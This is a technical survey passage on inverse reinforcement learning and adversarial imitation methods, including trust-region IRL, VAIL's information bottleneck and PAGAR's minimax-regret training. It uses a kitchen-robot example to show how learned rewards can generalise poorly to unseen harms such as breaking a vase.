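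R(x) = log q₀(x) + φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + …

Each φ is the discriminator's estimate of the log of the ratio of p(x) to the learner's probability of x at that stage. Each term corrects the sum of the terms before it. The final total is log p(x), so the reward no longer depends on the learner's current behaviour.

Freymuth and colleagues designed the method for experts who solve a task in several ways. In one test, a walker could go up or down at each of five steps, which gave 32 equally good paths. The policy used during training could represent about ten of them. When the researchers trained a larger policy on the finished reward, it also found good paths that the first policy had never explored. With a comparison method based on AIRL, the larger policy mostly kept to paths already explored. A reward that covers the other paths is more useful if someone blocks a few.

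However, the 8,000 demonstrations covered all 32 paths, so the extra paths were new only to the learner. In the kitchen example, the sum of the discriminators would equal the free scores from maximum entropy, with C and D tied for the lowest score. Summing the discriminators makes the reward less local to the policy, but the reward is still local to the demonstrated behaviour.

### Smaller steps

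Two later methods limit how far the reward or the policy can move in one round. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, prove that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour after a reward update is at least

(an estimate made with the old policy) − C × (largest change in any score)

An update that maximises this lower bound can't make the expert's behaviour less likely, provided the learner finds the best policy in every round. But C can be so large that it allows only tiny changes. With five actions, scores no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 374,000. Chen and colleagues therefore use a much smaller, adjustable penalty, which only approximates the guarantee.

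The guarantee also concerns only how well the reward explains the expert, so it doesn't help to distinguish route C from route D.

Chen and colleagues report some evidence of transfer. They learned a reward for Lunar Lander without wind, then trained a new policy on it in stochastic wind. Most of the flights they show landed well, but a few failed, and they give no success rate.

In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) address the problem that discriminator rewards are local to the current policy. They want a reward that a new learner can maximise from any starting point and, by doing so, learn to behave like the expert. Classical maximum-entropy IRL produces such a reward but is slow. GAIL makes only small policy updates, so its policy is never the best one for its current reward.

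Their solution lets the policy move a short distance, then corrects the reward to match. Suppose a robot takes routes A and B equally often, and an update puts A's reward 1 above B's. The best maximum-entropy policy for this reward takes A 73% of the time. If the limit on policy changes stops the robot at 62%, its policy is exactly the best one for a reward in which A leads by 0.5, so the algorithm halves the update. In general, the corrected step is the original step divided by 1 + η, where η is the multiplier that enforces the limit.

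In theory, the policy is optimal for the reward after each correction. The reward also includes a weighted record of earlier discriminators. Diwan and colleagues store the most recent ones and train a single network to replace the rest.

The finished rewards were tested by training new policies from scratch, first in the original environment and then under different dynamics. In the table, a score of 1 is roughly the expert's level.

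| Task and method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same environment | New policy, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Trust Region IRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Maze, AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant, Trust Region IRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Ant, AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah, Trust Region IRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 in wind, 0.30 in Mars gravity |
| Half-Cheetah, AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 in wind, −0.10 in Mars gravity |
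| Hopper, Trust Region IRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not tested |
| Hopper, AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | Not tested |

The middle column tests the reward away from the demonstrations, because a new learner begins with clumsy behaviour that the expert never showed. On Hopper, AIRL imitated the expert better than Trust Region IRL did, but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored only 0.12. A method can therefore imitate the expert better and still learn a worse reward.

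The comparison with AIRL under changed dynamics is less reliable. AIRL's score of 0.06 in the maze has an error of 0.64, and in Fu and colleagues' own maze test, AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. Trust Region IRL also benefited from a restricted reward, a weighted sum of learned features, so some of its success may come from the features. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. The weak result in Mars gravity shows that a reward that works for a new learner may not work in a very different environment.

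### Experts who differ

Villin and colleagues had the expert demonstrate in deliberately varied environments. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) instead relies on variation between experts who do the same task in different ways.

If we pool all the demonstrations, the most common habits look like part of the task. Ovinnikov and colleagues keep each expert's data separate and add a penalty. In the maximum-entropy version, the penalty for expert e is

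‖f̃ₑ − f‖²

where f̃ₑ is that expert's average feature totals and f is the learner's. A single learner can't match several experts on a feature that varies between them, so the penalty favours features on which they agree.

Disagreement between experts can help in the kitchen example. Suppose one person always takes route A, another B and a third C. If each route has its own feature, a learner that divides its trips equally still has a penalty of 0.67 for each person. The feature "vase broken" is zero for all three people, so a learner that leaves the vase alone has no penalty for that feature. The disagreement therefore favours the right feature, whereas fit to the demonstrations alone favoured the wrong ones earlier.

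The method depends on experts who vary in the things that don't matter. If nobody takes route C, the feature "passes the window" is also zero for everyone, and the penalty can't distinguish it from "vase broken". A habit that all the experts share would remain in the learned reward for the same reason.

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried this in a grid where three groups of experts took different paths to the same corner, with far more demonstrations of one path than the others. Ordinary maximum entropy overfitted to the demonstrated paths. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected all three paths. They then learned rewards for five simulated robots, changed the mass of the robots' bodies and trained new policies. The table gives the true returns for rewards learned with AIRL. The smoothness penalty is a standard one that discourages abrupt changes in the reward.

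| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Penalty for differences between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

On three of the five robots, the smoothness penalty accounts for most or all of the improvement, although it uses no information about who gave which demonstration. The new penalty has a clear advantage only on Ant and Humanoid. It also helped when the reward came from GAIL's discriminator, but the results were still poor, with 230 on Ant and 550 on Humanoid.

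The "experts" in this experiment were trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions. People differ in more systematic ways, which could make the method more useful or violate its assumption that all the experts share one underlying task.

### Testing a reward without knowing the answer

Arora and Doshi describe two ways to check whether a learned reward generalises. One compares the long-run value of the learned and correct behaviour in every state, which requires the true reward. The other holds back some demonstrations and checks whether the learned policy agrees with them. A team can use the second check with human experts because it doesn't require the true reward, but if the held-back demonstrations come from the same places as the rest, the check provides little evidence about other places. In Szot and colleagues' plane, for example, a fifth path from one of the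 same corners would fit the X-shaped reward as well as the bowl-shaped one.

Such a check could miss the benefit of Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty, which made no significant difference during the original training and helped only when they changed the dynamics.

Most of the experiments above use small control tasks with a known true reward. This makes the scores easy to interpret but gives the researchers information that a real designer wouldn't have. For example, Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty separately for each robot, and the best strength varied. A company that wants a household robot to learn from its customers has no true return to guide that choice.

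The tasks are also easy to pass. The point can cross the plane by any path without breaking anything, so the reward only needs to peak in the right place. None of the transfer tests includes a harm like the broken vase, which the expert avoided so consistently that it never appears in the data. To test for such harms, someone would have to decide in advance which unfamiliar outcomes are harmful and check that the learned reward scores them below the harmless ones.

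## Does restricting the discriminator give a more general reward?

A learned reward's scores for unfamiliar states come mostly from the learning algorithm, so restricting what the algorithm can learn is one way to improve them. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) limit how much information about a state the discriminator can use. Their imitation method, variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL), adds this limit to GAIL. They mainly wanted to make training more stable, but a discriminator that can't rely on fine details might also give a reward that works in more settings.

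### When the discriminator is too accurate

GAIL's reward stops guiding the robot when the discriminator is always right. Suppose a kitchen robot carries the cup one millimetre to the left of route A. It never visits exactly the same states as the expert, so a flexible enough discriminator can tell all its steps from the expert's. D is then 0, and so is the reward, −log(1 − D). A robot that breaks the vase gets the same reward, and moving half a millimetre closer to the expert doesn't raise it.

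Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* why this stops the learner from improving. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it led to more reward than the alternatives, so when all rewards are equal, the average update is zero. Diwan and colleagues also point out that the next policy update may take the learner to states that neither it nor the expert has visited, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary.

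An earlier remedy was to add random noise to the discriminator's inputs, so that the expert's states and the learner's overlap. But a small amount of noise has little effect if the two are far apart, and the right amount is hard to choose. Adding the noise inside the network doesn't solve this, because the network can learn to make its own signals so large that the noise no longer matters.

### A noisy code with a limit

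VAIL's discriminator has two parts. An encoder turns the state s into a random code z, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and variance σ²(s). A classifier then has to judge from z alone whether the state came from the expert. Together they minimise

E[−log D(z)] over the expert's states + E[−log(1 − D(z))] over the learner's states

subject to I(s; z) ≤ I_c

Here I(s; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the code reveals about the state, and I_c is the cap.

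Calculating the mutual information exactly requires p(z), the distribution of codes across all states, which is hard to compute. Peng and colleagues use a standard normal distribution r(z) in its place. If E(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s, then

average of KL(E(z | s) ‖ r(z)) = I(s; z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last term can't be negative, so keeping the left-hand side below I_c keeps the mutual information below it too. For each number in the code, the KL divergence is

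½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This grows if the encoder makes the signal μ very large or the noise σ very small, so the network can no longer avoid the noise by amplifying its signals.

To enforce the cap, Peng and colleagues add a penalty of β × (average KL − I_c) to the discriminator's loss and adjust β after every step:

β ← max(0, β + α(average KL − I_c))

The multiplier β rises when more information gets through than the limit allows and falls when less does. In tests, a fixed β that was too small performed the same as GAIL. A large fixed β sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy, and the adaptive β did best.

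The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(μ(s))). It uses the mean of the code, μ(s), instead of a random sample, so the noise affects how the discriminator learns but not the reward for a given state.

### Why the cap is below one bit

Half of the discriminator's training states come from the expert and half from the learner, so it takes one bit of information to identify a state's source. The code can't contain more information about the source of a state than about the state itself. If the code's information about the state is capped below one bit, the discriminator must therefore make some mistakes.

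The KL formula uses natural logarithms, so Peng and colleagues' usual cap of 0.5 is about 0.72 bits (one bit is log 2 ≈ 0.69). Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that any classifier that sees only the code must be wrong at least 4.8% of the time. On one of their tasks, a dance, VAIL's discriminator settled at about 80% accuracy, while GAIL's became almost perfect.

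Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two normal distributions, and it is easy to work out a version with numbers. Suppose the expert's positions on a line are centred on +5 and the learner's on −5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without a cap, the ideal discriminator's log-odds at position x are

½(x + 5)² − ½(x − 5)² = 10x

When there is a cap, we assume the encoder multiplies x by a constant and adds noise. The best encoder of this kind reduces the log-odds to 0.62x for a cap of 0.5 and to 0.084x for a cap of 0.1. The table shows the resulting rewards.

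| Position | No cap | Cap of 0.5 | Cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (typical learner) | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.044 | 0.504 |
| −4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.080 | 0.538 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 (typical expert) | 50 | 3.144 | 0.926 |

Without a cap, the reward at −4 is almost zero, so the learner gets no useful signal that it has moved in the right direction. With a cap of 0.5, the same step nearly doubles the reward. A tighter cap spreads the signal more evenly, but it also makes the reward for expert behaviour less than twice the reward for the learner's current behaviour.

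The cap alone doesn't guarantee this slope. Another encoder could give all negative positions one code and all positive positions another. It would meet the cap of 0.5 and classify slightly better, with 91% accuracy instead of 89%, because it uses no information on differences within each group. But the reward would again be the same at −5 and −4. Peng and colleagues prove that certain weights in the learner's gradient stay above a positive limit, but those weights multiply the encoder's slope, which is zero here. The smooth rewards they found in practice must therefore come partly from the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions.

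### Learning a backflip from one clip

Peng and colleagues tested VAIL on a simulated humanoid copying recordings of human actors. Every method except behavioural cloning learned each skill from a single clip. The table shows the average joint-angle error in radians and its spread over three training runs. The gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output near the expert's data.

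| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Spin kick | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL, noisy inputs | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.14 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.32 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |
| VAIL | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
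| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| Handcrafted reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

VAIL's error was less than half GAIL's on four of the five skills. On the backflip, adding noise to GAIL's inputs worked almost as well, and on running, GAIL with the gradient penalty was slightly more accurate than VAIL. With both the bottleneck and the penalty, the humanoid copied the dance more accurately than it did with the handcrafted reward. Behavioural cloning failed on every skill, with errors of 2.6 or more, even though it had about a hundred times as much data.

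Some of this success depends on knowledge the researchers built in. The discriminators in the GAIL and VAIL rows used different parameters at different stages of the motion, which was vital for the backflip and the dance.

VAIL also used a video to teach a simpler two-legged character to run. GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences both failed at this. VAIL's discriminator responded mainly to the area around the character, while GAIL's responses were more scattered.

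These experiments show that VAIL is a better imitator than GAIL. They give little evidence about whether its reward captures a task, because the score measures resemblance to the clip. Someone who only wants a safe backflip might not care where the arms are, but the score would still count different arm positions as an error.

### Reusing the reward in a mirrored maze

A better test is to train a new policy on the reward in a different environment. For this test, Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL, which tries to separate a reward g from a shaping term h. In the combined method, VAIRL, g and h each receive a noisy code instead of the state.

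They learned rewards in two mazes, then used those rewards to train new policies in mirror images of the mazes. The C-maze is the one from Fu and colleagues' experiments, and the S-maze is larger and has an extra wall. The table gives the true returns with standard deviations over five runs. Higher is better, but the two columns use different scales.

| Source of the reward | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
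|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL without the cap (β = 0) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| VAIL | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |

In the C-maze, VAIL's reward was clearly worse than GAIL's. The true reward is almost exactly minus the distance to the goal, so VAIL's return of −65.6 over 100 steps means the new policy was about 0.66 from the goal on average, against 0.05 for the expert. VAIL looks better than GAIL in the S-maze, but the spread of its scores is nearly twice their average. One run that scored 100 and four that scored 1 would give almost the same average and spread.

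Peng and colleagues recommend only VAIRL's reward for training new policies, but they don't explain why VAIL did so badly. One possible reason is that VAIL's discriminator still rewards the learner for being where the expert went. That route is blocked in the mirrored maze, and a smoother reward may draw the learner towards it from further away.

In the S-maze, AIRL failed with or without the gradient penalty, whereas VAIRL earned about half of the expert's return without the penalty and matched the expert with it. This is the best evidence that restricting a discriminator can help its reward transfer. In the C-maze, however, AIRL with the gradient penalty did as well as either version of VAIRL, so the bottleneck wasn't needed there.

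It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the cap. VAIRL without the cap still has the noisy encoders. Removing the cap made the reward much worse in the C-maze, but in the S-maze the return fell only from 74.0 to 62.3, well within the spread. Most of VAIRL's advantage over AIRL in the S-maze may therefore come from the encoders.

The best cap may also vary between tasks. Peng and colleagues used 0.5 in the C-maze and 0.05 in the S-maze. As with Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty, a designer would have no true return to guide the choice.

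Smoothness also happens to suit these mazes, where the true reward rises gradually towards the goal and there is no hidden harm to avoid.

### What the cap leaves out

Smoothing gives the learner a useful signal over a wider region, but the signal still points towards the expert because the cap doesn't change the learner's aim. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that an agent trained to fool a discriminator follows the teacher's trajectories as closely as possible.

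The cap also doesn't favour information that the designer cares about. Suppose the kitchen expert made all its trips in the morning, with the blinds open, and the learner practises in the evening, with the blinds closed. The learner also breaks the vase on one trip in ten. The blinds identify the expert perfectly, while the state of the vase gives only about 0.05 bits of information about who made the trip. If the cap is below one bit, the ideal encoder uses all of it on the blinds and leaves out the vase. The learner can't open the blinds, so nothing it does will raise its reward.

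The cap also favours an encoder that treats routes C and D alike, because information that distinguishes them doesn't help to identify the expert. A real network may still score them differently, perhaps because one is physically closer to the expert's route. If D passes just beside route A and C goes round the far side of the table, a smooth reward could rank D above C.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make a similar argument about regularisation in general. Early in training, a discriminator can identify the learner by its clumsiness. As the learner improves, the discriminator has to rely on differences that are increasingly irrelevant to the task. If an irrelevant feature is easier to use than a relevant one, strong regularisation can make the problem worse. According to *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*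 (2023), such features can lead the policy to meaningless behaviour.

In Żołna and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block. One version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200. When the researchers put two other blocks on the table, it scored about 30, because the discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, didn't solve the problem.

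They did not test VAIL's bottleneck, but there is reason to doubt that it would have helped. The bottleneck limits how much information the code contains, but not how complicated the encoder's calculation can be. An encoder could compare the blocks with all 100 memorised arrangements and pass on a slightly noisy yes or no.

Żołna and colleagues penalised the discriminator for telling apart the first ten frames of expert and learner episodes, before either has started the task. With this penalty, the arm scored about 180 despite the extra blocks. The improvement depends on the researchers knowing that differences in those frames are irrelevant, which the demonstrations didn't show.

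A discriminator can also be restricted to modest accuracy and still learn too little. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes GAIL agents for a game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball. The researchers used several methods to stabilise training, and the discriminator's accuracy stayed at 55–60%, but the agents played badly. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Staying close to the ball was part of the reward used to train the expert, so the discriminator had learned a real part of good play, but an agent can stay close to the ball without playing well.

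### The bottleneck in recent work

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines VAIL's bottleneck with a reward for exploring. The method was tested on six Atari games, with demonstrations that covered only a tenth of one life. VAIL alone averaged 37% of the expert's score and beat the expert in one game. The combined method averaged 5.33 times the expert's score, and 4.71 times without the imitation reward. Scores varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method benefits from games in which seeking novelty happens to earn points.

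VAIL is also a baseline for other methods, including Zhou and Li's PAGAR. The game-engine company Unity offered VAIL as an option in an early version of its machine-learning toolkit, but by default it was off and the gradient penalty was on.

There is little evidence that the bottleneck is better than simpler restrictions. Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways to regularise a discriminator, though the bottleneck wasn't one of them. Spectral normalisation did best overall, and dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques, came close. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any regularisation. Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones, perhaps because a discriminator can more easily overfit to people's quirks. These tests measured imitation, so they don't show which restriction gives the most reusable reward.

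Gradient penalties remain common in work on robot movement. *Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization* (2026) uses one to stop an overconfident discriminator from flattening the reward. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) also mentions penalties on the discriminator's raw output. *NIL* (2025) lists the bottleneck among earlier ways to stabilise training, but still describes rapid overfitting as a significant drawback of adversarial methods.

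Some researchers have therefore stopped training the discriminator alongside the policy. Diwan, Urain and colleagues add different amounts of noise to the expert's movements and train a network to estimate how close any movement is to the originals. They finish this training before the policy starts learning, so the reward no longer depends on the learner's current behaviour. Their method had a larger pose error than Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a later discriminator method by Peng and colleagues, on four of six skills and a smaller error on one. Diwan, Urain and colleagues also say their rewards generally represent only closeness to the expert's movements.

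AMP's discriminator has a narrower role than GAIL's because it only has to judge style. *FMP* (2026) explains that methods of this kind reward natural movement and use a separate task reward to determine which movement to make and when. The designer has to supply that task reward.

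## Does training against many candidate rewards produce acceptable behaviour?

Restricting the discriminator changes which reward the learner learns, but the learner still depends on a single reward that may be wrong. Zhou and Li's PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward) keeps every reward under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best, and trains a policy to do well under all of them. Zhou and Li hope that at least one of these rewards is task-aligned, in which case a policy that does well under all of them must be acceptable.

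### Regret over a set of rewards

PAGAR's candidate rewards are chosen with a tolerance t, like the one Kim and colleagues set for each demonstrator. Zhou and Li write it as δ = −t and also allow other measures of fit, such as GAIL's classification loss. If δ is at its maximum, the candidates are only the rewards that ordinary IRL would choose.

PAGAR then searches for the minimax-regret policy, the one whose largest regret across the candidate rewards is smallest. A policy's regret under a reward is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that reward.

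Suppose for now that the kitchen has no route C and that there are two possible rewards. The expert takes A three times and B once, losing an average of 0.125 under reward 1 and 0.025 under reward 2. A tolerance of 0.125 therefore admits both rewards.

| Route | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
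| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D (breaks the vase) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A robot that optimises reward 1 alone takes route D and breaks the vase. The minimax choice among single routes is A, which scores at most 0.1 below the best route under each candidate reward.

However, a robot that can vary its route does slightly better by this standard if it sometimes takes D. If it takes D on a share q of its trips and A on the rest, its regret is 0.1(1 − q) under reward 1 and q under reward 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1/11. The minimax robot therefore breaks the vase on one trip in eleven, because reward 1 might be correct.

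*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out that GAIL already trains its policy against a worst-case reward, with a penalty on some rewards. GAIL compares the learner with the expert, whereas PAGAR compares it with the best policy under each reward. A learner that exactly matches the expert may therefore still have some regret in PAGAR, even though it has nothing left to gain in GAIL.

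### The training loop

Nobody can calculate the best policy for every candidate reward in a large environment, so PAGAR trains a second policy to estimate it. The protagonist is the policy that the designer will eventually use. The antagonist tries to get the highest return under the current reward, and the gap between the two is an estimate of the protagonist's regret. Each round of training has four steps:

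1. Run both policies and record what they do.
2. Improve the antagonist by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
3. Improve the protagonist on the same reward, using both its own data and the antagonist's.
4. Change the reward to widen the gap between the two policies, with a penalty if the expert's performance falls outside the tolerance.

The fourth step is to search for a reward that exposes the protagonist's weaknesses. Zhou and Li found direct estimates of the gap very noisy, so they replaced them with two approximate bounds, each using data from only one of the policies.

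If the antagonist hasn't learned to do well under a reward, the estimate of the protagonist's regret will be too low, and the search may miss a reward that should have changed the protagonist's behaviour.

### What the theorems need

The argument behind PAGAR's guarantees makes two assumptions. The first is that the set contains a task-aligned reward under which every unacceptable policy has a regret of at least g. The second is that some policy has a regret below g under every candidate. The minimax policy's worst regret can't be larger than that policy's, so it is also below g. The minimax policy therefore has a regret below g under the task-aligned reward, and must be acceptable.

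Zhou and Li state the conditions in more detail. The first is that the set contains at least one task-aligned reward, and that all such rewards separate good policies from unacceptable ones by a wide enough margin. The second is that some policy can imitate the expert closely. If W is the distance between the expert's trajectories and the closest that any policy can get to them, and L measures how sharply a reward can change between similar trajectories, then the closest imitator's regret is at most

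L × W + t

This has to be small enough under every candidate reward, including the misaligned ones. A stricter version of the condition guarantees a policy well above the minimum standard.

The robot that breaks the vase once in eleven trips doesn't contradict the theorems. Once robots can vary their routes, reward 2 is no longer task-aligned, because a robot that takes A on 95% of its trips and D on the rest scores 0.95, more than one that always takes B. If "vase intact", which is task-aligned, replaced reward 2, the minimax robot would still take D once in eleven trips. Under that reward, a robot that breaks the vase very rarely has almost no regret, so there is no margin g if the designer forbids all breakages. If the designer tolerates breakages on one trip in ten, the minimax robot is acceptable.

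Another of Zhou and Li's theorems is based on the number of acceptable policies instead of regret. Suppose three of the kitchen's four routes are acceptable and at least one candidate reward is aligned, meaning that it ranks all three above D. Then any route that comes first or second under every candidate must be acceptable, because D comes last under the aligned candidate. To use this theorem, the designer has to know how many policies are acceptable.

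We can't tell from the demonstrations whether any of these conditions holds. For example, if the candidate rewards depend only on features that leave out the vase, the set may contain no task-aligned reward, and the expert's four trips would look the same.

The right tolerance is just as hard to find. In the earlier task with two places to reach, where maximum-entropy IRL rewarded only one of them, Zhou and Li show that PAGAR succeeds if δ is below 1.1, well under its maximum of about 2.8. The wider set of candidate rewards includes rewards for both places, so the minimax policy divides its efforts between them. The theorems don't guarantee this result, because no single step-by-step reward is task-aligned here.

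In the kitchen, a wider set has the opposite effect. With a tolerance of 0.05, only reward 2 qualifies, and the robot always takes A. With a tolerance of 0.125, reward 1 qualifies too, and the robot starts to break vases. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy performs. But to judge that, someone must already be able to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

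### Grid worlds and simulated robots

The strongest results for PAGAR come from two navigation tasks in small grids. In one, the agent must find a key and open a door, and in the other, it must find a gap in a wall. The layout changes every episode, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with GAIL and with VAIL, and compared the results with GAIL and VAIL alone and with IQ-Learn, which learns the long-run value of each action without learning a separate reward.

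With ten demonstrations, the PAGAR versions learned both tasks well with relatively little practice. With one demonstration, PAGAR with VAIL needed far fewer samples than VAIL alone. PAGAR also learned faster than GAIL with either of two designs for the discriminator's output, so its advantage on the key-and-door task didn't depend on one family of rewards.

The transfer test used ten demonstrations from the grid with one wall. The researchers then trained each method in grids with two walls, three walls or four rooms, with no expert demonstrations from those grids. PAGAR did better than GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn, but it kept adjusting its reward during this training. The test therefore shows that demonstrations from one grid can guide training in another, but not that a finished reward would work there without further adjustment.

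On simulated robots, PAGAR mostly reached the same performance as GAIL, VAIL and f-IRL in fewer rounds. On HalfCheetah it needed half as many rounds as GAIL and VAIL. But each round of PAGAR trains two policies and collects data from both, so the total amount of practice may have been about the same. IQ-Learn did badly on one of the robots, Walker2d, but Zhou and Li report that it beat PAGAR and the other methods by a large margin elsewhere.

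They also tested PAGAR on learning from fixed recordings, with no further practice. They combined it with a method called RECOIL and averaged the scores over four runs.

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
| Ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121.0 ± 5.9 |

The averages rose on three of the four robots. But RECOIL doesn't normally learn an explicit reward. The researchers had to add one and use a simplified version of PAGAR's objective, so some of the improvement may come from those changes.

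Zhou and Li expected PAGAR to work best on tasks with a clear pass or fail, because these leave a wider gap between aligned and misaligned rewards. The results fit this prediction, but the choice of δ could also explain them. In nearly all the comparisons with GAIL and VAIL on simulated robots, they set δ to its maximum, which in theory leaves only the rewards that IRL would have chosen anyway. Those comparisons therefore provide little evidence about whether a larger set of rewards helps.

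The navigation tasks did use a larger set, but success meant only that the agent reached its target. None of the tasks included a harmful shortcut like route D, so they don't test whether PAGAR avoids damage that never appears in the demonstrations.

### How far the policy can move from the expert

The candidate set is defined so that the expert's regret is never more than t. An exact copy of the expert is therefore already fairly safe by PAGAR's standard, and the theorems rely on a policy that is close to such a copy. PAGAR is most useful when an exact copy is impossible, for instance because there are few demonstrations or the environment has changed.

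A worst-case method doesn't have to copy the expert, though. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar set of rewards but maximises the worst return instead of minimising the worst regret. In its example, the expert takes a top route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. With a tolerance of 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. The method takes the bottom route because its worst return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. Among single routes, minimising the worst regret leads to the same choice, since the worst regret is 10 for the bottom route and 20 for the top one.

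The two criteria can also lead to different policies. Subtracting 100 from every score in one reward makes that reward the worst case for return, even though it doesn't change which policy is better. Regret is unaffected, because the best possible return falls by 100 as well.

Like inverse reward design, worst-case training tends to make a robot avoid whatever the expert hasn't shown. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, an expert crossed a grid with four kinds of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a larger grid that also had a fifth kind. The learner preferred the same terrain as the expert and avoided the new kind completely.

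A second experiment shows how extra demonstrations can reduce this caution. The learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block on its left and a yellow block on its right. The first expert had worked with only the blue block present and kept away from it. A learner trained on those demonstrations avoided both blocks. When the researchers added demonstrations from a second expert, who had worked with only the yellow block present and moved towards it, the learner began to use the space on the right too.

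The kitchen designer would also be happy with route C, but a minimax robot has no reason to use it while A is open. Some candidate rewards consistent with the expert's trips may give C a very low score.

If someone blocks A and B, the robot has to choose between C and D. The expert took neither, so if the candidate set lets each route's score vary independently, swapping the scores of C and D in any candidate gives another candidate. C's regret under the original reward equals D's regret under the swapped one. The minimax solution is to toss a coin, which breaks the vase half the time. Changing the tolerance wouldn't help, because both rewards in each pair fit the demonstrations equally well.

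### Averaging over the rewards

Bayesian IRL uses the same uncertainty in a different way. It begins with a prior, which gives each reward a probability before anyone sees the demonstrations, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. A robot can then choose the policy with the highest average return across the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities given the demonstrations. Because returns are weighted sums of rewards, this policy is also the best one for the average reward under the same probabilities.

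Suppose the kitchen robot starts with equal probabilities for rewards 1 and 2, and the expert's noise level is 1. After three trips by A and one by B, the probability of reward 1 falls to about 25%. The average scores are 0.98 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.25 for D, so the robot always takes A. It would switch to D only if the probability of reward 1 were above 10/11, or about 91%.

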